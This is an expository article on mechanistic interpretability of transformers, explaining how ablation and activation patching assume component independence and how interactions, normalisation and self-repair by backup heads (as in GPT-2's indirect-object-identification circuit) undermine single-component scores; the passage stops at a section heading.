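# Assumptions about component independence in methods for finding mechanisms inside transformer models

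## What it means for parts of a transformer to act independently

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain how a trained neural network arrives at its output. Researchers look for the internal parts that produce a given behaviour and try to work out what each part does. Most current work concerns transformers, the networks behind modern language models. Developers choose a transformer's general layout, but training sets the weights, the numbers that determine what it computes, so researchers have to recover the resulting procedure afterwards. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides this work into three steps: split the network into simpler parts, propose a function for each part, and test the proposals.

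Splitting a network into parts helps only if a person can learn something about one part without studying all the others at once. Sharkey and colleagues report that single neurons and attention heads, two of the parts that engineers already name, tend to respond to several unrelated things. Newer methods therefore learn their own units, which may be directions in the network's internal activity or pieces of its weights. Here, "component" means any part that a method treats as a unit. Every method relies on its components being independent in some sense, but the literature uses that word for at least four different properties, and a set of components can have one of them without the others.

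### How components combine

A transformer language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It scores every token in its vocabulary as a possible next token, and these scores are called logits. The model first turns each input token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and each layer then adds more vectors to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the original vector plus the output of every earlier layer.

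Two kinds of component contribute to the stream. An attention head brings in information from other positions in the text, so it can, for example, copy a name from the start of a sentence to its end. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms the vector at one position without looking at the others. Researchers say that components "read" from the stream and "write" to it. By this they mean that a component takes its input from the stream through a matrix multiplication and adds its output vector back in. Within one layer of a model such as GPT-2, the arithmetic is:

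- stream after attention = incoming stream + output of head 1 + output of head 2 + … + output of the last head
- stream after MLP = stream after attention + output of the MLP

Elhage and colleagues describe the attention heads of a layer as "independent and additive". The usual formula stacks the results of all the heads and multiplies the stack by one large matrix, and they show that this equals a sum with one term per head. The equality is exact, so removing a head subtracts only that head's vector from the sum at that layer. But this result covers only the heads' outputs. Most of their analysis also leaves out MLPs and normalisation, two of the places where separate contributions get mixed.

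The mixing happens when a later component reads the sum. Normalisation rescales the stream before each reading so that its overall size stays fixed. Suppose one head writes 3 units in some direction and another head writes 4 units at right angles to it. The total has length 5, so after rescaling to length 1 the next component receives 0.6 from one head and 0.8 from the other. Without the head that wrote 4 units, it receives 1 from the remaining head, whose own output has not changed at all. (Real layer normalisation also subtracts an average, which makes no difference to the point.)

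Inside an MLP, an activation function passes large positive inputs almost unchanged and shrinks strongly negative ones to nearly zero. A neuron with a negative bias can therefore stay close to zero when it receives either of two signals alone, but respond when it receives both. Attention heads also have a nonlinear step, the softmax, which converts scores for the available tokens into weights that sum to one, so raising one token's score reduces the weight on the others.

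The residual stream always carries other information past any given component, and the component's output then goes through the same nonlinear steps as that information. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that the two have purely additive effects if the rest of the network acts on them as a linear function plus a constant. A transformer may come close to this on some pairs of inputs, but nothing in its design guarantees it.

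### Switching components off and on

Researchers measure what a component contributes by changing it and recording the effect on a number called the readout. A common test case is indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the correct next word is "Mary". The usual readout is the logit difference, which is the score of the right name minus the score of the wrong one. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied this task in GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Across 100,000 such sentences, the logit difference averaged 3.56, and the right name scored higher 99.3% of the time.

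The simplest change is ablation, which replaces a component's output with an uninformative value. Wang and colleagues consider zero an arbitrary choice, since later components may depend on the usual level of a signal. They also found that using zero gave noisy results, and instead used the component's average output over other sentences. Averaging removes whatever varies between those sentences, such as which name an attention head outputs, and keeps what they have in common, such as the fact that the head outputs a name.

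Activation patching replaces a component's output with the one it had on another prompt. The clean run uses the prompt under study, and the corrupted run uses a changed prompt that removes or alters the relevant information. The choice of corrupted prompt matters because patching can only detect components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. Swapping the roles of Mary and John changes which answer is right, whereas the prompts that Wang and colleagues used for their averages contain three unrelated names, so no name repeats and no answer is right.

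Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, distinguish two directions:

- Noising inserts a corrupted activation into the clean run. If the readout falls, the model needed the clean activation to maintain the behaviour.
- Denoising inserts a clean activation into the corrupted run. If the readout recovers, that activation was sufficient to restore the behaviour.

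Heimersheim and Nanda warn against treating these as mirror images that should give the same answer, and a case with two components shows why.

### Two components under three rules

Suppose components A and B feed a single output. A component is "on" when it has its clean value and "off" when it has its corrupted one. Heimersheim and Nanda compare an AND rule, under which the output needs both components, with an OR rule, under which either is enough. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adds a rule under which the contributions sum, with each component adding 0.5 in this example.

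| A | B | AND | OR | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| on | off | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| off | on | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| off | off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Noising starts from the top row and switches something off. Denoising starts from the bottom row and switches something on. Subtracting the relevant rows gives the effects:

| Change | AND | OR | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noising A alone | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
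| Noising B alone | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Denoising A alone | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Denoising B alone | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Changing both, in either direction | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The joint effect is 1 in every column, but the single effects differ. Noising one component at a time gives A and B a total effect of 2 under AND and 0 under OR. Denoising one at a time reverses these errors, which is why a search that uses only one direction recovers some gates only partially, as Chen and colleagues show. Under the sum rule, both directions agree, and the single effects add up to the joint effect.

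A single number captures the difference between the columns. Write Y(A on, B on) for the output in the top row, and so on for the others. With B on, switching A on raises the output by

Y(A on, B on) − Y(A off, B on).

With B off, switching A on raises it by

Y(A on, B off) − Y(A off, B off).

If A acts independently of B, in the sense that B's state makes no difference to A's effect, these two quantities are equal. The interaction is the amount by which they differ:

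**Interaction = Y(A on, B on) − Y(A on, B off) − Y(A off, B on) + Y(A off, B off)**

The formula gives 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 for AND, 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 for OR, and 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0 = 0 for the sum. It requires four runs of the model, one for each row of the table, and no assumptions about the model's internals. Vaidyanathan and colleagues use it to split a patching effect into a pure part and an interaction, taking A as a single component and B as everything that bypasses it.

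When the experimenter measures by denoising, the interaction also equals the joint effect minus the sum of the single effects. For AND, this is 1 − (0 + 0) = 1. With noising, the same subtraction gives a result of the same size but opposite sign, which for AND is 1 − (1 + 1) = −1. A negative interaction in one paper can therefore describe the same arrangement as a positive one in another.

Whether two components interact depends on the readout as well as on the particular pair of clean and corrupted inputs. Suppose that A and B each add 2 to a logit difference that starts at 0. Measured in logits, their interaction is zero. The corresponding probability of the right name rather than the wrong one is 0.50 with both components off, 0.88 with either one on, and 0.98 with both on, which gives an interaction of −0.28. The components behave the same way in both cases, but a probability of 0.88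 has little room left to rise.

### Four properties that share a name

Components have additive effects when the effect of changing several of them together equals the sum of their separate effects. The interaction formula tests for this property. Researchers rely on it when they score components one at a time, by ablation or patching, and then use the scores to choose or judge a group.

Statistical independence concerns the data and involves no intervention. Features are learned directions that each represent a concept, and two features are statistically independent if the presence of one in a text doesn't change how likely the other is. Methods that learn features from a model's activations, such as sparse autoencoders, rely on a weak form of this independence, because they need examples in which one concept appears without the other. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) note in *From Isolation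 to Entanglement* that no method can separate two perfectly correlated concepts without further assumptions, although in theory a few examples in which the concepts differ can be enough.

Whether effects add does not depend on whether the components are statistically independent. If A and B are each active in half of all prompts, independently of each other, their interaction under the AND rule is still 1. Conversely, A and B might always be active together in ordinary text while the output is still the sum of the two.

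Separate control means that changing one feature changes only the concept it represents. Steering, in which researchers strengthen or weaken a feature to alter what a model does, depends on this. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) gives the idea a formal basis. It defines families of edits that researchers can treat as setting the separate variables of a redescribed model, even when the variables are spread over many of the same neurons.

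Features whose effects add are not always separately controllable. Suppose pushing one feature raises a sentence's score for positive sentiment by 2 and its score for past tense by 1, and pushing another raises them by 1 and 2. Pushing both raises each score by 3, so the effects add exactly, but pushing either feature alone changes both scores.

Mueller and colleagues showed in Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B that steering effects can be additive without giving separate control over each concept. They labelled sentences for voice, tense, sentiment and subject domain, found the sparse autoencoder feature that best tracked each concept, and steered with one feature or two. The sum of the single effects predicted the joint effect almost perfectly, with R² (the share of variation explained) between 0.98 and 1.00. They also computed a selectivity score, the change in the intended concept divided by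 the total change in the others. A score below 1 means that the unintended changes together outweighed the intended one. The score averaged between 0.25 and 0.84 across models and types of autoencoder, even when the correlation they built into the training data was only 0.1. The sentences came from an artificial grammar with only four labelled concepts, so these figures are a poor guide to how often steering one concept changes others in ordinary use.

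Parameter decomposition, which splits a model's weights into pieces that add up to the original, assumes that the pieces a model does not need on a given input can be removed in any combination. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) defines a piece as unimportant on an input to the extent that a researcher can remove it without changing the output. Removing all the unimportant pieces, some of them, or a fraction of each should not change the output. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) equivalently requires that any subset of pieces that includes the important ones be sufficient for the output.

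This requirement is stricter than it may sound. Under the OR rule with both components on, an experimenter can remove either A or B without any loss, but not both, so at least one of them has to count as important. Removing all the components at once is also an inadequate test. If two components contribute +1 and −1 to the output, deleting both leaves the output unchanged, but deleting only one shifts it by 1. They therefore fail the requirement even though their effects are additive.

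Removability can also hold where additivity fails. If the AND example had a third component, C, with no influence on the output for the given input, C would be removable in any combination, but A and B would interact as strongly as before. The removability requirement covers only the components a model doesn't use on an input and does not restrict how the others work together.

### The heads behind the IOI task

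This would matter less if real models followed the sum rule. The IOI task gives some idea of how closely they do, because Wang and colleagues traced it to specific attention heads. They propose that the model finds the names in the sentence, discards any name that occurs twice, and outputs the one that remains. They attribute most of the model's performance on the task to a circuit, meaning a subset of components and connections responsible for a task, that contains 26 of the model's 144 heads. The 26 heads fall into seven groups. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, counting from zero.

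| Group | Heads | Role in the example sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Duplicate-token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal that the name has occurred before |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Give the same signal by another route, using the output of the previous-token heads |
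| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Carry the signal to the end of the sentence and steer the name movers away from "John" (S stands for subject) |
| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At the end of the sentence, attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to names in the same way but lower their logits |
| Backup name movers | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Contribute little in normal operation, and take over when ablation removes the name movers |

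The purpose of the negative name movers is uncertain, but Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads hedge the model's prediction and so limit the penalty for confident mistakes. The backup group is also loose, consisting of the eight heads outside the other groups that have the largest direct effect after the name movers are removed. Only four of them closely resemble name movers.

Heimersheim and Nanda associate AND-like behaviour with components in series, where a later head depends on an earlier one, and OR-like behaviour with redundant components in parallel. For example, the S-inhibition heads depend on the heads that detect the repeated name, while the backup name movers offset the loss of the name movers, a form of self-repair.

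The same circuit also contains two signals whose effects nearly add. The S-inhibition heads transmit both signals, which carry the repeated name's position in the sentence and its identity. Wang and colleagues patched in the output of these heads from altered sentences to change each signal separately. The logit difference was 3.55 with both signals intact, 2.45 with a random identity, −0.99 with the position reversed, and −1.96 with both changes. The interaction formula gives 3.55 − 2.45 + 0.99 − 1.96 = 0.13, which is small compared with the total change of 5.51. When they reversed the identity signal instead of randomising it, the interaction was −0.39 and the total change was 6.71.

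## Ablating one component

In most investigations, the researcher first ablates one component, reruns the model on the same prompts and records how far the readout falls. This takes fewer runs than changing two signals separately and then together. Scoring all 144 heads in GPT-2 small takes one extra run per head.

The score measures the head's contribution only if the replacement value removes information without adding anything misleading, and the other components contribute what they would have with the head in place. Experiments have found that each condition often fails.

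### What goes in the component's place

Researchers usually replace a component's output with zero, its average, or its output on another prompt drawn at random (resample ablation). Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, added a constant trained to do as little damage as possible. They compared the options on the IOI task in GPT-2 small, measuring damage as the expected difference between the ablated model's predictions and the full model's. The last column below gives the damage from the trained constant as a percentage of the damage from each replacement, for the median attention head or MLP.

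| Replacement | What later components receive | Trained constant's damage as a share of this one's |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | A vector of zeros | 11.1% |
| Mean | The component's average output over the task's prompts | 33.0% |
| Resampled | Its output on a random prompt from the task | 17.7% |
| Matched prompt | Its output on the same sentence with different names | 88.9% |
| Trained constant | The fixed vector that does the least damage | 100% |

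Zero, the mean, a random draw and the trained constant do not depend on the current prompt, so substituting any of them deletes the same information. Li and Janson therefore attribute any difference in damage to what the replacement adds, which they call spoofing. The inserted value may cause later components to respond as if the prompt were different, or it may conflict with signals elsewhere in the model in a way that never occurred during training. On this account, for the median component, the inserted value caused two thirds of the damage from mean ablation and almost nine tenths of the damage from zero ablation.

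The choice also changes which components appear to matter. Li and Janson ranked the components by damage under each method and compared the rankings with the one from matched prompts, which disturb the context least. The rank correlation was 0.91 for the trained constant, 0.83 for the mean and 0.59 for zero. However, the constant is trained to minimise damage at the output, so it may settle on a value that later components happen to respond well to. It limits spoofing but does not stop other parts of the model from compensating for the ablation.

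A component may never produce an activation of zero, and it may never produce its average activation either. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, repeats Neel Nanda's example of two neurons whose activations always lie on a circle. Their mean is the centre of the circle, which no prompt produces. Combining values from different real activations can also create an unnatural state. Suppose natural activations fill a disc of radius r. Taking the first coordinate from the disc's rightmost point and the second from its topmost point gives a point outside the disc, √2 × r from the centre. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove that swapping coordinates in every possible way produces points outside the original shape unless that shape is a box aligned with the axes.

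Their small worked network illustrates the possible harm. One of its hidden units adds the first two inputs, subtracts the last two and outputs zero if the result is negative. On the four natural inputs, (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) for class A and (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) for class B, the unit always outputs zero. Adding the average difference between the classes (A minus B) to the first class B input gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The unit now outputs 0.5, and the network's answer changes to A. The answer changed through a unit that plays no part in classifying the natural inputs, yet the experiment appears to confirm that the average difference encodes the class.

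Grant and colleagues also found that three common interventions, not including plain ablation, produced unnatural activations. They don't consider every such shift harmful. If moving an activation in some direction doesn't affect later layers, the output stays the same. A shift can also seem harmless on the prompts a researcher tests but change the answer on others.

Replacing a component's output usually also shrinks the residual stream, which changes what every later component reads after normalisation. Rushing and Nanda measured this in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) for one head in Pythia-160M, a small open model, on the tokens where that head contributed most. At the final normalisation, the stream was smaller for 91% of these tokens when the head's output was replaced with a resampled one, 99% when it was replaced with the mean and 100% when it was replaced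 with zero.

### What the drop measures

A component's direct effect is the amount its output vector adds to a logit, with the final normalisation held at its clean scale. Its total effect is the drop in that logit when the component is ablated, which also includes any changes the ablation causes in later components. The two effects are equal if ablation changes neither the later components' contributions nor the normalisation scale, which is the independence assumption behind single-component scores.

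Rushing and Nanda define self-repair as the gap between a head's direct effect on a logit and the drop in that logit when the head is ablated. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the right token's logit and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, then changes elsewhere in the model have made up the other 0.3. At least two arrangements can produce these numbers. In the table, A is the ablated head and B is a later component.

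| | B is a backup | B is a counterweight |
|---|---|---|
| A's direct effect | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B's contribution with A intact | 0 | −0.3 |
| B's contribution with A ablated | 0.3 | 0 |
| Output with A intact | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Output with A ablated | 0.3 | 0 |
| Drop | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The backup does nothing until A fails. The counterweight subtracts part of A's signal whenever A is active, and stops when that signal disappears. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) draw a similar distinction with a toy model and call the counterweight's behaviour erasure. The interaction between A and B is −0.3 in both arrangements, so neither the drop nor the interaction shows whether B is a backup or a counterweight. Removing B alone does, because the output stays the same if B is a backup and rises by 0.3 if B is a counterweight.

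### Why a zero effect does not show irrelevance

With a perfect backup, the drop would be zero. Philosophers of causation have long discussed cases like this, and Mueller applies two of them to neural networks. In the first, Suzy and Billy each throw a rock, and both rocks hit a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so it would still break if one throw were removed. This is called overdetermination, and it corresponds to the OR rule with both components on. Testing one component at a time would lead to the wrong conclusion that neither contributes to the output.

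In the second case, called preemption, Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle, and Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Mueller classes backup heads as preemption because the active head prevents the backup from having its effect. He expects single ablations to find the active head but miss the backup, whose effect appears only after the active head is removed. However, ablation finds the active head only if the backup is imperfect. A perfect backup would leave the output unchanged, just as the bottle would still break without Suzy's throw if Billy never missed.

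Ablating one of two redundant neurons can have little effect, Mueller argues, because each can push a later unit most of the way to its maximum, leaving little for the other to add. Effects in a neural network are a matter of degree, so each neuron may still leave a small trace, but researchers tend to discard components whose effects fall below a threshold. Mueller suggests activating components where they are normally inactive, as well as ablating them where they are active. It is less clear how much simultaneous overdetermination matters in practice. In 2024, he acknowledged that nobody had yet demonstrated it in a large language model, though examples of preemption already existed. He thought parallel causes more often contributed additively.

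### The evidence for self-repair

Wang and colleagues found backup name movers in the IOI circuit. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured the same heads again in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. On their prompts, removing all three name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29. The eight backup heads already had a combined direct contribution of 0.57 before the ablation, and this rose to 1.68 afterward.

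Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout was the cause. Dropout is a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to rely on any one of them. McGrath and colleagues tested this on a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family that was trained without dropout. They gave it 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport a named athlete plays. On each prompt, they replaced the output of a whole attention layer with its outputs on 15 other prompts and measured the logit of the token that the intact model ranked highest.

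Later layers compensated even though the model was trained without dropout. When McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 18, for example, attention layer 20 contributed more. They named this compensation the Hydra effect. Late MLPs, which lower the logit of the preferred token in the intact model, lowered it less after the ablation. At the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, the size of the lost contribution explained 92% of the variation in compensation across prompts. Dropout is therefore not necessary for self-repair, although it may still have contributed to the backup heads in GPT-2.

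Removing a whole attention layer is a large change, and factual prompts are a narrow sample of text. Rushing and Nanda instead ablated single heads, using a million tokens of general training text for the Pythia models and two GPT-2 models, and smaller samples for other models. For many heads in later layers, the total effect of ablation was smaller than the direct effect, so self-repair also occurs in ordinary text. It was rarely complete, and its size varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the other components restored more than the head had contributed, and the prediction improved. For many heads, the direct effect did not reliably predict how much ablation would worsen the model's predictions.

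Part of the repair comes from normalisation alone. Let S and S′ be the size of the final residual stream before and after the ablation. If no other component responds, then

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect.

Suppose the original logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5, and removing the head shrinks the stream so that S/S′ is 1.02. The logit changes by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31, instead of the −0.5 expected from removing the head's contribution alone. A change of about 2% in the size of the stream therefore offsets more than a third of that contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that, across many layers, normalisation offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on the tokens where it matters most. They treat this figure as a rough indication because the ratio can take extreme values, which they had to cap between 0 and 100%.

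Some of the remainder comes from a few neurons in late MLPs. Each MLP layer in Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons, yet the most responsive neuron in the last layer offset at least 10% of a chosen head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. Such neurons usually behave like the counterweight in the table, with a negative contribution that shrinks after the ablation. Which neurons respond most varies from prompt to prompt. In Pythia-160M, no single neuron was among the ten most responsive on more than 16% of the tokens studied. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have one clear explanation.

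They also offered a speculative explanation for backup heads. Several heads in successive layers may be able to do the same job. The earliest would do it and write a signal that the job is done, and the later ones would act only if that signal were missing. In support of this, when they gave the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers normally receive, the backup heads began to copy names. But induction heads do not seem to have such backups, so the explanation would apply to some tasks at most.

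### Finding the components that compensate

If a backup is perfectly inactive in the intact model, no measurement of that component in the intact model can distinguish it from an irrelevant one. Gong and colleagues prove this for scores based on a component's activation, its gradient and its own ablation effect. Their remedy is to ablate each candidate twice, once with a chosen set of primary components in place and once with that set removed. The candidate's score is

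size of its effect with the primary set removed − size of its effect with the primary set intact.

The method measures the size of an ablation's effect by the change in the model's whole output distribution, so it does not require a known right answer. A component that matters equally in both conditions scores zero.

With the three IOI name movers as the primary set, a randomly chosen backup head outranked a randomly chosen head outside the backup group 94% of the time, compared with 60% under ordinary single ablation and 50% by chance. The result depended on which heads were removed. Gong and colleagues found 16 other sets of three heads, at similar depths, whose removal did similar damage, and using these sets instead lowered the 94% figure to 40%. They then removed the name movers and held the documented backups at their clean outputs, which prevented the backups from responding. This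 removed a further 0.57 of the logit difference, so the backups' response does sustain the behaviour.

Outside this well-studied example, the evidence is weaker. In 12 tests across four kinds of mechanism, the scores agreed with a separate measure of repair in 11, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. The method also needs a primary set to start from, and the researcher has to find that set by other means. (Studies that remove backup heads in pairs come up under joint testing.)

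### Ablation as a dose

All these experiments compare an intact component with a removed one. That comparison cannot show whether another component responds only once the disturbance reaches a certain size or responds in proportion to it throughout. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) therefore vary the size of the disturbance in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. They argue that self-repair mostly reflects couplings that are already active in the intact model.

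They asked four instruction-tuned models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, whether short factual statements were true. They paired each true statement with a false one that differed only in the fact asserted. They measured the verdict as the average logit of the right verdict tokens minus the average logit of the wrong ones. In each model, one or two MLP neurons, which they call the core, accounted for 53 to 57% of the total effect on the verdict.

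Let a be a core neuron's activation on a statement and a′ its activation on the partner. The midpoint is m = (a + a′)/2 and the contrast is Δ = a′ − a. Setting the neuron to any value v then delivers a dose

**λ = 2(m − v)/Δ.**

A dose of +1 leaves the neuron at its clean value, and a dose of −1 gives it the partner's value. A dose of 0 puts it at the midpoint, where it carries no information about the verdict.

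Replacing a neuron's activation with one fixed value can have different effects on different pairs of statements. For example, a neuron might have activation 5 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner, so the midpoint is 3 and the contrast for the true statement is −4. If the neuron's average over the dataset is 2.5, mean ablation gives 2(3 − 2.5)/(−4) = −0.25 on the true statement, slightly past neutral (0). Zero ablation gives 2(3 − 0)/(−4) = −1.5, which is more than a full reversal (−1). On the false statement the contrast is +4, so zero ablation gives +1.5 and strengthens the signal it was meant to remove. For another pair, with activations of 3.2 and 2.8, mean ablation gives −2.5 on the true statement, compared with −0.25 for the first pair.

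To see how a later component responds, Ahmad and colleagues use a nested intervention:

1. Set the core to dose λ on the statement and record the readout.
2. Keep the core at that dose, and replace the later component's activation with the one it has on the partner statement when the core there is also at dose λ, measured from the partner's own clean value.
3. Subtract the second readout from the first.

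The result, E, is the later component's contribution to the right verdict in the disturbed model. A positive value means that it supports the verdict and a negative value that it opposes it. The core's own loss is present in both readouts and cancels. For doses between −1 and +1, they propose that

**E = own + γλ.**

Here "own" is what the component contributes when the core is neutral, and γ is its coupling to the core. A component with a negative γ is a counterweight, which contributes more to the right verdict as the core's signal weakens, while one with a positive γ is a relay, which passes the signal on.

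One Mistral neuron has a fitted own value of −0.393 and a fitted γ of −0.398. It contributes −0.393 − 0.398 = −0.79 logits when the core is intact, and −0.393 + 0.10 = −0.29 logits at a dose of −0.25, as in the mean ablation above. An experimenter who compared only these two states would see the neuron make up half a logit after the damage, even though γ is the same in both. Another Mistral neuron has an own value of +0.095 and a γ of −0.093. It contributes 0.002 logits when the core is intact, so it looks idle, but it contributes 0.095 when the core is neutral. A component can therefore resemble a dormant backup because two opposite influences cancel in the intact model.

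Ahmad and colleagues used only the weights to choose which components to test, picking the single neurons and similarly small units that most strongly promote or suppress words about truth and falsity. The core could influence 81 of them. Of these, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, 52 negative and 16 positive. The researchers fitted each line to doses of +1, 0 and −1, then tested it at the two half doses. There, the lines accounted for 65% of the variation in Mistral, 80% in Gemma, 90% in Qwen and 91% in Llama.

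They repeated the experiment on the IOI task, using name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core. Ten heads of the published circuit lie in later layers, where the core can affect them. Seven of these followed the law, all with negative slopes: negative name mover 10.7, name mover 10.0 and five heads that Ahmad and colleagues class as backups. Head 10.7 had by far the steepest slope, at −0.89, and the next steepest was −0.13. Two of the other three heads barely responded. The response of the third, 11.10, followed a curve that became nearly straight when the researchers added 10.7 to the core.

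### Standing couplings and recruited backups

If a standing coupling explains the compensation, a small drop after ablating A reflects A's actual net effect. In the counterweight column of the earlier table, that net effect is 0.2, which accounts for all of the intact output. A's direct effect of 0.5 overstates its influence because B always cancels part of it. With a true backup, A supplies the whole intact output of 0.5, so the drop understates its role in normal operation. Researchers can also measure a standing coupling without ablating anything, by making mild changes within the natural range. The independence assumption still fails, because the interaction is −0.3 in both columns and single ablations cannot predict the result of removing A and B together.

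The evidence for the linear law is narrower than the paper's title suggests. Ahmad and colleagues studied one main task at one answer position and chose components with a readable link to truth or falsity, so the 52 to 16 split may not hold for other components. The half doses lie between doses used in the fit, so predicting them mainly shows that the response is smooth, and most smooth responses look fairly straight over a short enough range. A quadratic curve also predicted the half doses more accurately than the line did. The absence of a sudden jump is still evidence against a switch in the components they tested.

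The response of most components levels off beyond a dose of −1, and ordinary ablations are often in that range. Mean ablation falls outside the range from −1 to +1 for 40% of IOI prompt pairs at head 9.6 and for 8% at head 9.9. For those prompts, the law does not explain the compensation that earlier studies recorded. Ahmad and colleagues also accept that their results do not rule out that a component with almost no coupling in the intact model could become active after damage.

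In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) find that after an ablation, some heads subtract less and other components contribute more. When they ablated ten of the heads in GPT-2 XL that retrieve the right name in the IOI task, the rest of the model restored 0.97 logits. Copy-suppression heads, such as 10.7 in GPT-2 small, act against whatever name the model is about to output. In GPT-2 XL, these heads accounted for 0.32 of the restored logits by subtracting less. Other heads and MLPs supplied 0.51, and normalisation accounted for most of the rest.

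The increase of 0.51 could still reflect standing couplings, since even a component with a positive contribution can have a negative slope. But Gupta and colleagues also removed the retrieval heads' output from the input of selected backup heads while leaving it in place for all other components. The backup heads' contributions, which had increased after full ablation, now barely increased. The retrieval heads' output was evidently not suppressing them directly and proportionally, so any standing coupling would have to pass through other components, as it does for head 11.10.

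The amount of compensation also depends on the model. Gupta and colleagues calibrated their ablations in six Pythia models to remove a direct contribution of about 0.8 logits. They then repeated the ablations while holding the copy-suppression heads and the most responsive backups at their clean outputs.

| Pythia model | Direct contribution removed | Drop when other heads can respond | Drop when the responding heads are held |
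|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.73 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | 0.82 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.46 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.77 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 1.02 |

In the three smaller models, an ordinary ablation gives these heads a score slightly below zero, which would suggest that the model does better without them. In the 12B model, the score is about two thirds of their direct contribution. One reason for the difference is that the copy-suppression heads subtract about 1.1 logits in the intact 410M model but only 0.2 in the 12B model, so the larger model has less suppression to lose when the heads are ablated. Holding the responding heads at their clean outputs makes the drop larger at every size, so it is a practical way to check whether compensation has distorted a single-component score.

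## Patching one component between two prompts

An ablation score depends on the state of the rest of the model. Researchers can control that state by holding other heads at their clean outputs or by using activation patching. Activation patching uses two prompts, so a researcher can measure a component's effect once while the rest of the model processes the clean prompt and once while it processes the corrupted one. If the component acts independently of the rest, the two measurements match.

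### Four runs of the model

Call the clean prompt a, the corrupted prompt a′ and the component M. M(a) is the component's activation on the clean prompt, and Y is the readout. Four runs cover every combination:

| Run | Prompt | Component's activation | Readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | a | M(a) | Y(a) |
| Noising | a | M(a′) | Y(a, M(a′)) |
| Denoising | a′ | M(a) | Y(a′, M(a)) |
| Corrupted | a′ | M(a′) | Y(a′) |

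Noising measures how far the readout falls from the clean run, and denoising measures how far it rises from the corrupted run. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call these the natural indirect effect (NIE) and the pure indirect effect (PIE):

- NIE = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′))
- PIE = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′)

Subtracting the second from the first gives the interaction term:

**INT = Y(a) − Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a′)) + Y(a′)**

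So NIE = PIE + INT, where INT is the interaction from the AND and OR example, with A as the component and B as everything that bypasses it. All components use the same clean run and the same corrupted run, so scoring all 144 heads of GPT-2 small in both directions takes 290 runs per prompt pair, compared with 146 for one direction.

The terms come from mediation analysis, which epidemiologists use to estimate how much of an exposure's effect on an outcome passes through an intermediate variable, the mediator. Gao, Li and Luo (2022), in *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators*, give the same formula for what they call mediated interaction. But researchers don't all use the terms the same way. In 2001, Judea Pearl defined the natural indirect effect as the quantity that Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the PIE, so readers can't tell from the label alone which way an experimenter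 patched.

Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, give two simplified medical cases. In the first, acid reflux inflames the oesophagus, and the inflammation can lead to cancer but heals if the reflux stops. Giving someone the inflammation without the reflux, which corresponds to denoising, would cause no cancer, so the PIE is 0. Preventing the inflammation in someone with reflux, which corresponds to noising, would prevent the cancer, so the NIE is 1 and the interaction is 1. In the second, heavy radiation permanently damages the gonads, which causes infertility whether or not the exposure continues, so both effects are 1 and the interaction is 0. The noising test alone would give the same result for both diseases.

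### Why any component can interact

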